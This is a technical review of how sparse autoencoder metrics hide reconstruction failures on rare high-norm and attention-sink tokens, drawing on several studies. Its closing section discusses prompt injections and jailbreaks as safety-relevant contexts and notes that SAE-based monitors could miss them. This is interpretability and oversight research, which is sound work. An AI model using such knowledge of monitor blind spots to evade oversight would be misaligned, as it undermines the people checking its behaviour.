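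chanind-goodfire removed these tokens from training and then used them as a test. The study asked how far researchers can reduce numerical precision when they train SAEs. Lower precision saves memory, which allows a larger dictionary on the same hardware. Much of the memory goes to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each update. Together they are called the optimizer state.

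The study compared eleven precision recipes on one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-3B. Each SAE in the main comparison had 32,768 features, about 100 of them active per token, and trained on 500 million tokens. Training left out the first position and all special tokens, so the tokens at the start of a sequence were new to every SAE. For Gemma, the errors on those tokens were:

| Recipe | Error relative to full precision |
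|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, 32-bit optimizer state | 0.99 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication (three versions) | 0.98 to 1.05 |
| 16-bit weights and optimizer state | 1.22 |
| 8-bit integer optimizer state with stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 8-bit integer optimizer state | 23.46 |
| 4-bit integer optimizer state | 24.41 |
| 8-bit integer optimizer state and 8-bit multiplication | 30.91 |
| 8-bit floating-point optimizer state | 65.68 |

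The usual measures showed almost none of this. Explained variance on the kinds of tokens used in training was 0.815 at full precision and 0.806 with 8-bit integer optimizer state. That is a rise of about 5% in the error ratio, while the error on sequence-start tokens rose more than twentyfold.

The study also tested the SAEs on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks with 334,092 prompts per model. In each task, a simple classifier uses only one, two or five SAE features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The 8-bit SAEs scored 0.0027 lower than the full-precision SAEs on Gemma and 0.0015 lower on Qwen. Full-precision SAEs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056 on Gemma and 0.0040 on Qwen, so neither drop is distinguishable from noise.

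There was also no clear difference on RAVEL, a causal test. Karvonen and colleagues describe it as checking whether editing SAE features can change one fact without disturbing related ones, for example making the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

For the classification tasks, it is roughly right to say that the average diluted the failure. The explained variance of 0.806, however, covers only the kinds of tokens that remained in training, so no error on a sequence-start token could have changed it, however large.

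#### Is the cause unfamiliarity or length?

An SAE might do badly on these tokens only because it never trained on them. chanind-goodfire checked this with a class of excluded tokens whose norms were about 0.78 times the ordinary norm. All eleven recipes reconstructed that class about as well as full precision, with errors between 0.94 and 1.24 times as large. On Gemma's late special tokens, which have high norms, the 8-bit recipe was 27.2 times worse than full precision.

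This is good evidence that unfamiliar tokens cause trouble only when they have high norms, although it rests on one low-norm class. But the size of the failure does not simply increase with the norm. Relative to ordinary tokens, Qwen's sequence-start tokens have about four times the norm of Gemma's, but the 8-bit recipe was only 5.59 times worse on them.

A likely explanation is that coarse rounding leaves small errors in many weights. The encoder multiplies its weights by the activation, so an error that is harmless at ordinary length can become large when the activation is 14 times as long.

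Results with stochastic rounding support the idea that rounding causes the error. Suppose stored values must be whole numbers and each update adds 0.1. Rounding to the nearest whole number discards every update, so the value never changes. Stochastic rounding instead rounds up 10% of the time, so ten updates add 1 on average. Changing only the rounding method reduced the error on Gemma's sequence-start tokens from 23.46 to 2.10 times that of full precision. At a million features, stochastic rounding used no extra memory and made each training step about 1.6% slower.

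#### How bad is 23 times worse?

The figure of 23.46 compares two SAEs, so it does not show whether the worse one is actually bad. The study also divided each SAE's error on sequence-start tokens by the same SAE's error on ordinary tokens. It did this for twelve SAEs, all with 16-bit weights and 8-bit integer optimizer state, that differed only in dictionary size and training length:

| Features | 114M tokens | 227M | 455M | 909M |
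|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 7.98 | 14.9 | 33.4 | 147 |
| 131,072 | 19.8 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 568 |
| 524,288 | 270 | 304 | 5,508 | 2,286 |

The values span a factor of 690 across the twelve SAEs, yet the same SAEs scored between 0.7747 and 0.7918 on the classification tasks, a difference too small for the benchmark to detect. Researchers normally make SAEs larger and train them longer to improve reconstruction, but here both changes mostly made it worse on the excluded tokens. Low precision doesn't fully explain this, because at full precision the ratio still rose from 2.77 to 17.34 when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 features.

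What these ratios mean depends on how error is defined. Suppose the SAE with a ratio of 33.4 has an error ratio of about 0.19 on ordinary tokens, as in the main comparison. Gemma's sequence-start tokens have about 188 times the squared norm of ordinary ones. If the study compared plain squared errors, the SAE's error on sequence-start tokens is only about 3% of their squared norm, a smaller share than on ordinary tokens. If the study first divided each error by the token's squared norm, the error ratio on sequence-start tokens is about 6.5, far worse than predicting the mean.

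The two readings would have opposite effects on a pooled score. With one such token in every 1,024 and a mean activation near zero, adding the tokens back would give an explained variance of about 0.83 on the first reading and −0.17 on the second. The mean per-token error ratio would barely change either way. So the 23-fold deterioration is well established, but it isn't clear that the 8-bit SAE in the main comparison has collapsed. The SAE with a ratio of 5,508 almost certainly has collapsed. Even if that ratio compares plain squared errors, the SAE's relative error is about 29 times higher on these tokens than on ordinary ones, which is probably worse than outputting zero.

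8-bit optimizer state gave a similar result with Matryoshka, a different SAE design that trains nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. Error on the excluded tokens was 42.81 times that of full precision. The classification benchmark detected a drop this time, but only of 0.0061. Matryoshka SAEs vary less from seed to seed, so the benchmark can detect smaller differences.

### One token in a thousand

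In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Francesco Cagnetta and Santiago Acevedo used existing SAEs for five language models to study how long features stay active in a text. They first had to show that the SAEs' reconstructions were accurate enough to use in place of the original activations. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the squared error, so they excluded such tokens in every model.

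That share alone wouldn't prove poor reconstruction, but the authors say that these SAEs do not reconstruct such activations well.

Cagnetta and Acevedo first dropped the start marker in models that have one. They then excluded every token whose squared norm was more than 20 times the median for its layer. This cutoff, about 4.5 times the median norm, falls in a wide gap between ordinary and high-norm tokens.

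| Models | Tokens excluded by the cutoff | Change in explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B | At most 0.4% | Less than 0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | At most 0.9% | Less than 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | At most 0.4% | Much larger, because these tokens held most of the error |

The cutoff removed more tokens from Pythia-160M than from any other model, but Pythia-160M's score hardly changed. High-norm tokens lower a pooled score only if the SAE reconstructs them worse than the rest. For the Gemma and Llama models, the small change is not evidence about the start marker, because the authors had already dropped it.

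After the exclusion, explained variance was above 0.7 at every layer of all five models and above 0.8 at most of them. Reporting it this way is fair for the paper's purpose. The paper averages the behavior of features over many tokens, so one token in a thousand has little influence, and it states the cutoff, its effect and the reason for it. Still, a reader who looks only at the explained variance would conclude that the Qwen3-8B SAEs are about as reliable as the others, which is true for more than 99% of tokens but not for the rest.

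The authors checked their main measurement more thoroughly. It tracks how similar activations are at different distances from each other in a text. They clipped extreme values in every layer, then repeated the analysis of Gemma 2 9B without clipping and found the same pattern across layers. The equivalent check for explained variance would be to report the unfiltered score for Qwen3-8B next to the filtered one.

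### Explained variance of 0.77 and −184

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report the most extreme case. A standard SAE encoder scores each feature by an inner product, which can be written as

score = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos(w, x)

where w is the feature's encoder vector and x is the activation, measured from the SAE's decoder bias. Doubling the length of the activation doubles every score. Since normalization removes length before the model's own blocks read the activation, Naihin and Stambler argue that an SAE should mostly ignore it too. They fixed the length of w at one and replaced ‖x‖ with ‖x‖^a, where training chooses a. (They also let training set an overall scale.) With a = 1 the encoder behaves like the standard one, and with a = 0 it ignores length.

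They trained both kinds on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens, 65,536 features and an average of 80 active features per token. In the version with a single shared exponent, a settled at 0.26. They then sorted tokens by norm into four equal groups and computed explained variance within each group:

| Tokens | Standard SAE | Cosine SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| Lowest quarter by norm | 0.738 | 0.732 |
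| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 |
| Highest quarter by norm | −183.5 | 0.329 |

In the highest quarter, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the original activations. An independently trained SAE for the same model scored −136 there. These figures seem to show that two SAEs with the same overall score differ enormously on a quarter of all text.

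#### Can both scores be right?

Naihin and Stambler address the apparent contradiction in a footnote. The score for each quarter divides by the variance within that quarter, while the overall score divides by the variance of all tokens. They argue that the highest quarter has comparatively little variance, so a large error there adds only modestly to the overall ratio.

This doesn't work if both scores cover the same tokens and every token in the highest quarter behaves as described. A reconstruction 9.5 times as long as x must miss x by at least 8.5 times its length, whatever direction it points in. So for each of these tokens

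‖x − x̂‖² ≥ 8.5² ‖x‖² ≈ 72 ‖x‖²

The quarter of tokens with the highest norms must hold at least a quarter of the total squared norm. The total squared distance from the mean can't be greater than the total squared norm. Therefore

pooled error ratio ≥ 72 / 4 = 18

The explained variance over all tokens would be −17 or lower, but the paper reports 0.77. The footnote's explanation can't reconcile the figures, because this argument doesn't depend on the variance within the highest quarter.

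Perhaps only a few tokens in the highest quarter behave this way. The score of −183.5 means that the squared error there is 184.5 times the variance within the quarter. For the pooled error ratio over all tokens to be only 0.23, that variance would have to be at most 0.5% of the overall variance, so the vectors in the highest quarter would have to be nearly identical. But Delisle and Tan found that only about 0.8% of activations in this model's early and middle layers have extreme norms, so nearly all of the highest quarter must be ordinary tokens with varied content. If the few extreme tokens dominate the overall variance, they also dominate the variance within the quarter, and the overall score should be very poor.

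The choice of average doesn't resolve it either. Naihin and Stambler write that they compute explained variance "per token and aggregated", which might refer to averaging the per-token error ratios. If 0.8% of tokens had error ratios of about 184, those tokens would add 1.5 to that average and lower the explained variance to about −0.7.

The most plausible explanation is that the two scores cover different tokens, with the worst ones left out of the overall score. The appendix with the quartile scores doesn't specify the tokens or the averaging, but other details fit this explanation. The paper lists the quartile scores under a different experiment from the overall score. According to the paper, its metrics follow SAEBench, which leaves out special tokens. The standard SAE's scores also rise steadily over the first three quartiles. If the ordinary tokens in the highest quartile continued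 that trend to about 0.79, the average of the four would be 0.767, almost exactly the overall score.

The ratio of 9.5 is then probably an average over extreme and ordinary tokens. If a few extreme tokens dominate the quarter's variance, reconstructing them in the right direction but about 14.6 times too long would produce the score of −183.5. The SAE rebuilds ordinary tokens at about the right length, so including them in the average could bring the ratio down to 9.5.

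On this reading, the standard SAE does collapse on high-norm tokens, but the collapse affects about 1% of tokens, not a quarter. The matching overall scores of 0.77 are also real, but they probably describe only the ordinary tokens. The paper also measured how well single features match human concepts. The cosine SAE scored 0.808 and the standard SAE 0.667, averaged over three training runs, and this comparison doesn't depend on the quartile scores.

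### Why some SAEs fail and others don't

SAEs of similar size can rebuild high-norm tokens almost exactly or miss them by many times their length. The clearest difference between them is whether they trained on such tokens:

| SAEs | High-norm tokens in training | How features are selected | Result on high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan, Qwen-2.5-7B | Kept | 64 per token | Dominant direction rebuilt almost exactly |
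| Qwen Scope, Qwen3-8B | Removed | 50 or 100 per token | Poor, with a pooled error ratio above 1 at layer 7 |
| chanind-goodfire, Gemma-2-2b | Removed | Average of 100 | From 2.77 times the error on ordinary tokens to over 5,000 times |
| Naihin and Stambler, standard SAE | Not stated | Average of 80 | Reconstructions far too long |

An SAE trained on high-norm tokens learns to reconstruct them because squared error gives them so much weight. These tokens point in nearly the same direction, so a few features can reduce a very large part of the loss, and the SAE learns those features quickly. If an SAE is trained without these tokens, its loss gives it no incentive to learn that direction.

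This makes it likely that Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE didn't train on them either. Suppose one token in 1,000 is 100 times as long as the others and has an error ratio of 184. Its squared error is then 1.84 million times the squared length of an ordinary token, and it contributes about 8,000 times as much to the loss as the other 999 tokens combined. An error that large would be unlikely to remain after training on 500 million tokens, since a single feature could remove most of it. There is also circumstantial evidence. The Qwen Team credits its norm filter to 2024 work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, and Naihin and Stambler used a training library from Marks's lab. If the library applied a similar filter, it would have kept the tokens on which their SAE fails out of the training data.

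Lack of exposure doesn't explain why some reconstructions are too long. An SAE that had failed to learn the direction would miss most of the activation and have an error ratio near 1. To reach a ratio of 184, it has to add a great deal that isn't there. This can happen with BatchTopK, which Naihin and Stambler used, as did chanind-goodfire in the main comparison. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens, so one very long activation can push thousands of features above the cutoff at once. If the SAE instead keeps a fixed number of features per token, that number can't grow. A longer activation then raises every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same apart from small effects of the biases.

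A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an SAE has m features pointing in random directions in d dimensions, and its encoder and decoder use the same directions. About half of the features have a positive inner product with any given activation. If the activation is long enough for all of these to pass the cutoff, their contributions add up to about m/(2d) times the activation. For Naihin and Stambler's SAE, this is 65,536/8,192, or 8, compared with their figure of 9.5. Some of the agreement must be luck, because trained features aren't random and the 9.5 figure probably mixes different kinds of tokens. But the formula also predicts that the problem gets worse as the dictionary grows, as chanind-goodfire found. For Gemma-2-2b, m/(2d) rises from 7 with 32,768 features to 114 with 524,288.

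Naihin and Stambler's counts are consistent with this. Both SAEs averaged 80 active features per token overall, but on tokens that activated features found only in the cosine SAE, the standard SAE averaged 328 and the cosine SAE averaged 122. The standard SAE's features with no counterpart in the cosine SAE had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms.

The cosine encoder avoids this overshoot because its scores depend only weakly on length. With a = 0.26, a token 100 times as long as another gets scores only about 3.3 times as high. But its reconstruction score of 0.329 on the highest quarter is much worse than the 0.73 to 0.78 on the other three. If the cosine SAE didn't train on high-norm tokens either, its reconstructions of them are probably much too short, since features that are 3.3 times as active can't easily add up to a vector 100 times as long.

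## Does an error on a high-norm token change what the model does?

Some of the worst scores on high-norm tokens probably come from reconstructions with roughly the right direction but the wrong length. Squared error penalizes these reconstructions heavily, but they may hardly affect the model's blocks, which take a normalized copy of each activation as input. An error's weight in the average should depend on how much it changes the model's predictions.

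### Swapping direction and length

Naihin and Stambler tested this in Qwen3-8B without using an SAE. At each of three layers they took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts, and gave one token either the direction or the norm of the other. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities. If p is the model's original probability for each possible next token and q is its probability after the swap, then

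KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. Swapping directions caused 219 times as much divergence as swapping norms in the comparison they highlight, and between 87 and 2,560 times as much across the three layers. The ratio grew with depth.

These ratios understate how much norm matters. Two random tokens usually have fairly similar norms but very different directions, so swapping the norm is a smaller change than swapping the direction. In another test, Naihin and Stambler scaled a token's norm by factors from 0.5 to 5 and compared the effect with using a random direction at the original norm. Direction still mattered more, but only by a factor of 2.2 at layer 9, 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27.

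The swaps also provide little evidence about high-norm tokens. Delisle and Tan found that about 0.8% of activations in this model's early and middle layers have extreme norms. At that rate, only about 8 of the 500 random pairs would include one.

A different test found exceptions in shallow layers and in some other models. Naihin and Stambler removed one SAE feature's direction at a time from the activations and measured the divergence. They then checked whether the effect on each token was more closely related to the cosine between the activation and the feature, which ignores length, or to the inner product, which includes it. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine was the better predictor for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In Pythia-2.8B, it was better for nearly all features in shallow layers but only 40% at layer 24, and two other models that use LayerNorm showed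 a similar decline. The Qwen percentages partly reflect mixing tokens with very different norms. Among tokens of similar norm, the cosine was the better predictor for only 40% to 70% of features.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and then divides by their spread, whereas RMSNorm only divides. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the subtraction preserves some information about length, but they call this an open question. The explanation is doubtful because multiplying an activation by five also multiplies the average and the spread by five, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. In both kinds of model, length affects later computation mainly through the residual stream, where each block adds its output to the unnormalized activation.

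### What length does in the residual stream

Suppose an ordinary token's activation has length 1, and later blocks add a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The result points 45° away from the original activation. If an SAE reconstructs the activation at twice its length and the later blocks add the same vector, the angle is only 27°, so the error in length has become an error of 18° in direction. Deeper layers have fewer blocks after them to add anything, so less of an error in length can become an error in direction. This fits the larger ratios that Naihin and Stambler found in those layers.

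The same error in length has much less effect on a high-norm token, because the middle layers add very little compared with the spike. If their additions come to a hundredth of the activation's length, doubling that length reduces the angle by which they turn the activation from 0.6° to 0.3°. Errors in length therefore matter least on the tokens that a pooled score weights most heavily.

This holds only while the reconstruction contains the spike. If the SAE leaves it out, the direction changes completely, and the middle layers add too little to restore the spike. In Llama 2 7B, where the spike lasts from layer 2 to layer 31, an SAE that dropped it just after it formed would give the wrong direction to about 29 layers. Adding a spike to an ordinary token would also do harm, because normalization would shrink that token's real content to almost nothing for the same layers.

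The length of a spike could still matter near the end of the model. The late block that cancels the spike reads a normalized input, so it should subtract about the same amount whatever the length of the reconstructed spike. If the spike were rebuilt at twice its proper size, a full-sized spike would then remain. This is an untested inference from the mechanism. The error would probably affect only the token's own prediction and the last layer of attention.

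Errors on a sink token can also spread further than most. A token's activation affects later tokens only to the extent that they attend to it, and many heads at almost every later position attend to the sink. If a reconstruction changes the sink's direction, it changes both the key that those heads match against and the value vector that later tokens receive. In a context of 1,024 tokens, one bad reconstruction at the start can affect the 1,023 positions after it. A per-token average gives that error a weight of 1/1,024, which is far too low if the direction is wrong. A pooled average weights it far too heavily if only the length is wrong.

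### Removing massive activations

Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 2 7B up to the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrote these values in at most a few coordinates, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
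| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. The model evidently depends on the spike but not on its exact size, so Sun and colleagues compare it to a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

The third row also shows that squared error can be a poor measure of harm. The two largest values averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Replacing them with their means causes a typical squared error of about 141² + 83², or 26,800, on one token. The median coordinate in this model is about 0.2 in magnitude, which suggests that an ordinary token's squared norm is only several hundred. A sum of squared errors would count this harmless change as heavily as the complete loss of dozens of ordinary tokens.

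Delisle and Tan's PC1 result need not contradict this, because their experiment does not isolate the effect of errors on high-norm tokens. The loss in Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.6 to 8.4 when they set each token's PC1 value to the average over all tokens, whereas Sun and colleagues averaged only over massive activations. Based on the norms that Delisle and Tan published, their replacement would remove about 98% of the spike from high-norm tokens. It would also push every ordinary token about 280 units along PC1, more than four times its usual distance from the mean for ordinary tokens.

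#### Large differences between models

The damage in Llama 2 turned out not to be universal. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention on a much wider range of models, with the usual start marker in place. These are some of their results on WikiText, with the rise in loss calculated from the perplexities:

| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Perplexity, massive activations set to zero | Rise in loss |
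|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 2.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 0.005 |

The rise in loss is more than a thousand times larger in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in Gemma-3-12B. Even within the Gemma 2 family, the smaller model is badly affected and the larger one only slightly. Setting the values to their mean instead left the perplexity of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.2-1B unchanged to two decimal places.

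In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, removing massive activations changed perplexity by less than 1%. Yet in GPT-2's middle layers, the first principal component accounts for about 97% of the variance, nearly all of it due to the first token. A pooled score for GPT-2 would therefore seem to depend mostly on activations that can be removed with little effect on perplexity.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the intervention happens at only one layer. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be damaged, but they noticed a weak pattern in which damage tended to be severe where the values rose quickly in the first few layers and then stayed constant, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon-2-11B, where the values rise in several steps through the middle layers, perplexity only went from 4.91 to 5.28, probably because the later steps rebuild much of what the intervention removed.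 If an SAE placed after the last of these steps removed a spike, the error might do more harm. Gemma-7B is an exception, since it has an unusual spike in its last layer and the damage is still enormous.

#### Partial removal and models trained without spikes

In a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues set part of the first token's attention input to zero in every layer after the spike forms, starting with the coordinates that have the largest learned RMSNorm weights. The original model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.4%. Accuracy was 64.6% to 64.9% with 10% to 70% of the coordinates set to zero, but fell to 37.9% with all of them set to zero.

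The choice of coordinates matters, since masking random ones, or those with the largest activations, substantially reduced performance. The effect also depends on the task or the fine-tuning. In a version of the model fine-tuned for math, masking the whole input changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 20.3% to 20.9%, but reduced accuracy on the harder Math500 from 43.0% to 38.3%. An SAE could apparently lose a large part of a sink token's activation with little effect on performance, but the size of that loss alone is not enough to tell whether performance suffered.

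A model can also learn to work around the missing input. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned with all of the first token's attention input at zero, average accuracy on the five benchmarks was 62.2%, not far below the original. The 7-billion-parameter models that Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained from scratch point the same way:

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 |
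| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 520 |
| Extra normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Bounded function in place of normalization | 10.0 | 153 |
| Attention with a learned gate for each channel | 10.0 | 202 |

The gate scales each channel of the attention output according to the current activation. It also cut the measured frequency of sinks from 46.0% to 4.5%, whereas the normalization changes left sinks common. None of these designs made the model worse at predicting text, so a model can perform well without large spikes. A standard model depends on them because it learned to use them during training.

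*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) proposes that attention sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with one another, while massive activations limit mixing between sink tokens and ordinary ones. The theory explains why extra attention biases, gates and changes to normalization can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. In an experiment that fully suppressed massive activations, removing the sink token's value vector, which is what other tokens receive when they attend to it, could restore the sinks. This suggests that massive activations serve partly to keep the sink token from contributing much content.

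These experiments don't provide a fixed weight for errors on high-norm tokens that would suit every model. A more direct approach is to put the reconstructions into the model and measure how its behavior changes.

### Splice cost and divergence scores

To calculate the splice cost, a researcher runs the model on some text and records its average prediction loss, L_original. The researcher then runs it again with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations at one layer:

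splice cost = L_spliced − L_original

The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens, so an SAE could scramble those predictions without changing the loss. KL divergence would detect this because it compares the whole distribution.

Researchers often convert splice cost to a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

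loss score = (L_zeroed − L_spliced) / (L_zeroed − L_original)

The divergence score is similar, but uses KL divergence from the original predictions instead of loss. Both scores are easy to misread because zeroing the residual stream nearly destroys the model. If the loss is 2.5 originally, 3.0 with the SAE and 12.5 with zeros, the loss score is a high 0.95 even though the SAE has raised perplexity by 65%.

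Both measures also average over positions. Suppose an SAE reduces the probability of the correct next token by a factor of about 150 at one position in 1,000 and has no effect elsewhere. The loss at that position rises by 5, the average loss rises by 0.005, and the loss score in the example falls from 1 to 0.9995. If a rare kind of content appears only at that position, a failure on that content barely changes the score.

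A failure on a sink token should be easier to detect, because it can harm the predictions at all later positions. For such failures, splice cost is a better measure than either average of error ratios. But it detects them only if the evaluation replaces the sink token's activation. If a researcher leaves the original activation in place at the start marker, later tokens still have an intact sink to attend to, and the result can look good even if the SAE would have destroyed the sink.

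Naihin and Stambler compared a standard SAE with a cosine SAE. The standard SAE had an explained variance of −183.5 on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, yet both SAEs had the same divergence score (0.985) and loss score (0.993). The evaluation may have left out the worst tokens, as the overall explained variance probably did. The standard SAE's reconstructions may also have had the right direction and only the wrong length, in which case normalization would have removed most of the error. Or the errors may have damaged the model's output, but at too few positions to change the third decimal place of the scores. If zeroing the activations raised the loss by 10, a score of 0.993 would correspond to a rise of 0.07 in the average loss, which is as much as 14 failures like the one above would cause in every 1,000 tokens.

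If the splice test included these tokens and only the length of their reconstructions was wrong, the error behind the enormous negative score had little effect on what the model does. If the test left them out, the matching splice scores are no evidence about them.

### Errors of equal size

Errors of the same length can change a model's predictions by different amounts. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. The whole distribution of effects shifted upward, so the difference was not due to a few extreme tokens.

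Gurnee described the errors as pathological. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts how two follow-up studies that year, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found a more ordinary explanation. When they replaced the random direction used as a baseline with the direction from one real activation to another, the SAE errors no longer did extra harm. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions mostly points where activations rarely vary, and the model may be insensitive to changes there. SAE errors point more often in directions that the model uses. The original comparison therefore shows that two errors with the same squared length can have quite different effects, but not that SAEs make unusually destructive mistakes.

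Engels and colleagues also examined which tokens have large errors. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on 300 contexts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which left about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a token's squared error from its activation. On tokens not used to fit it, the formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error for most SAEs, though less in the first and last few layers. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they also found that multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, which means the larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

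So errors on particular tokens are systematic. Adding more text to an evaluation makes the average more precise but does not cancel the errors on difficult tokens, and with a larger dictionary, mostly the same tokens rank worst. If those tokens come from one subject or style of writing, a good average could hide a lasting weakness there. The result mainly concerns ordinary tokens, since the first 200 positions include the usual attention sink.

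Engels and colleagues then split each error vector into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activation and a part that it can't. When they put the two parts into the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. This supports using error size as a rough guide to harm on ordinary tokens, but it doesn't establish that the same proportion holds for a spike thousands of times larger than a typical coordinate.

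### Splicing only the sink tokens

No published experiment appears to put SAE reconstructions into a model only at its sink tokens. The nearest is a version of Gurnee's test that replaced the activation at a single position, the 32nd token of each context, and followed the effect over the next 16 tokens. The reconstructions still generally did more than twice the harm of random errors, both at that position and at later ones, so an error on one token carries over to others. But GPT-2's norm spike is on the first token, so this was a test of ordinary tokens.

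To test the sinks, a researcher would need to run the model three times on the same text, using reconstructions at the sink tokens only, at all other tokens only, and at every token. They would also need to record the loss at each position, since a small effect on every later token and a large effect on one can produce the same average. If the mechanism is right, an SAE that rebuilds the spike at the wrong length should change little in the first run, apart from the sink token's own prediction. If the SAE misses the spike altogether in a model like Mistral-7B, the first run should come close to the collapse that Owen and colleagues saw when they set the massive activations to zero.

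## Which summary shows how a tool performs in rare, safety-relevant contexts?

A safety-relevant context is text in which an overseer would need to know what the model is representing, because missing it could lead to harm. Examples include a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker plants in a web page or email for an AI agent to read), a request for help with something harmful, and an answer that the model internally represents as false. If an SAE reconstructs activations badly in such a context, a monitor built on its features could miss the problem, even if the SAE scores well on ordinary text.

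### Rare, high-norm and safety-relevant

Rarity, high norm and relevance to safety don't have to occur together. Rarity depends on the text. Harmful requests might make up one in many thousands of everyday chats but half of a test set. Norm is measured on an activation at a particular layer, so the same token can have a high norm in the middle of the model and an ordinary one at the end. Relevance to safety depends on what the overseer needs to find out. A start marker has a high norm in many models but carries no information about the text after it, while a misspelled place name can be rare without having a high norm or being relevant to safety.

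A token can also be common and almost meaningless but very important to a monitor. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to detect harmful intent in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A probe that read only the marker at the end of the user's turn did about as well as one that took the strongest signal from anywhere in the prompt. The researchers suggest that the model gathers information about harmfulness at that marker. In some chat models, the same marker is also the end-of-text token, which evaluations often leave out of the score.

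### Norms and errors in chat text

We have so far found no measurements of activation norms in prompt injections, harmful requests or deceptive answers, so any link between these contexts and high norms is unproven. Most of the tokens involved seem more likely to have ordinary norms. An injected instruction, for example, consists mainly of ordinary words, which rarely have high norms.

The closest evidence on reconstruction concerns chat templates, the fixed markers that show who is speaking. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye et al., 2025) trained SAEs on chat models and reported squared error separately for special tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one baseline SAE had about 20 times as much error on special tokens as on all tokens. For an SAE trained with the paper's own method, which processes each conversation separately, the ratio was about 5. But the paper did not divide these errors by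 the tokens' norms, and the special tokens probably include Llama's start marker, which has a very high norm, so the 20-fold difference could come entirely from differences in norm.

Comparing two SAEs on the same special tokens avoids this problem. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an SAE trained on general documents had 23 times the special-token error of one trained on separate conversations, or 54 times with a different SAE design. For SAEs trained on conversations joined end to end, the factors were only 1.8 and 3.2. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from whether the training text contained conversations.

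Researchers often use an SAE on text unlike its training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, using documents from the pre-training distribution, and then applied it to chats with later versions of the model. Explained variance on the original documents would not measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations from chats, or activations that further training has changed.

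*At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) scores each input by adding the squared error, divided by the median error on the SAE's training data, to a measure of how unusual the active features are. Putting typos in half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7 in a small GPT-2 model. As the formula is written, a token with the median error adds only 1 to this score, so the rise of 41 would come mostly from the feature term unless reconstruction had become much worse.

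Suresh and colleagues also counted the features activated by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference was guaranteed because the researchers chose these features for that correlation. The counts also don't measure how well the SAE reconstructed the activations.

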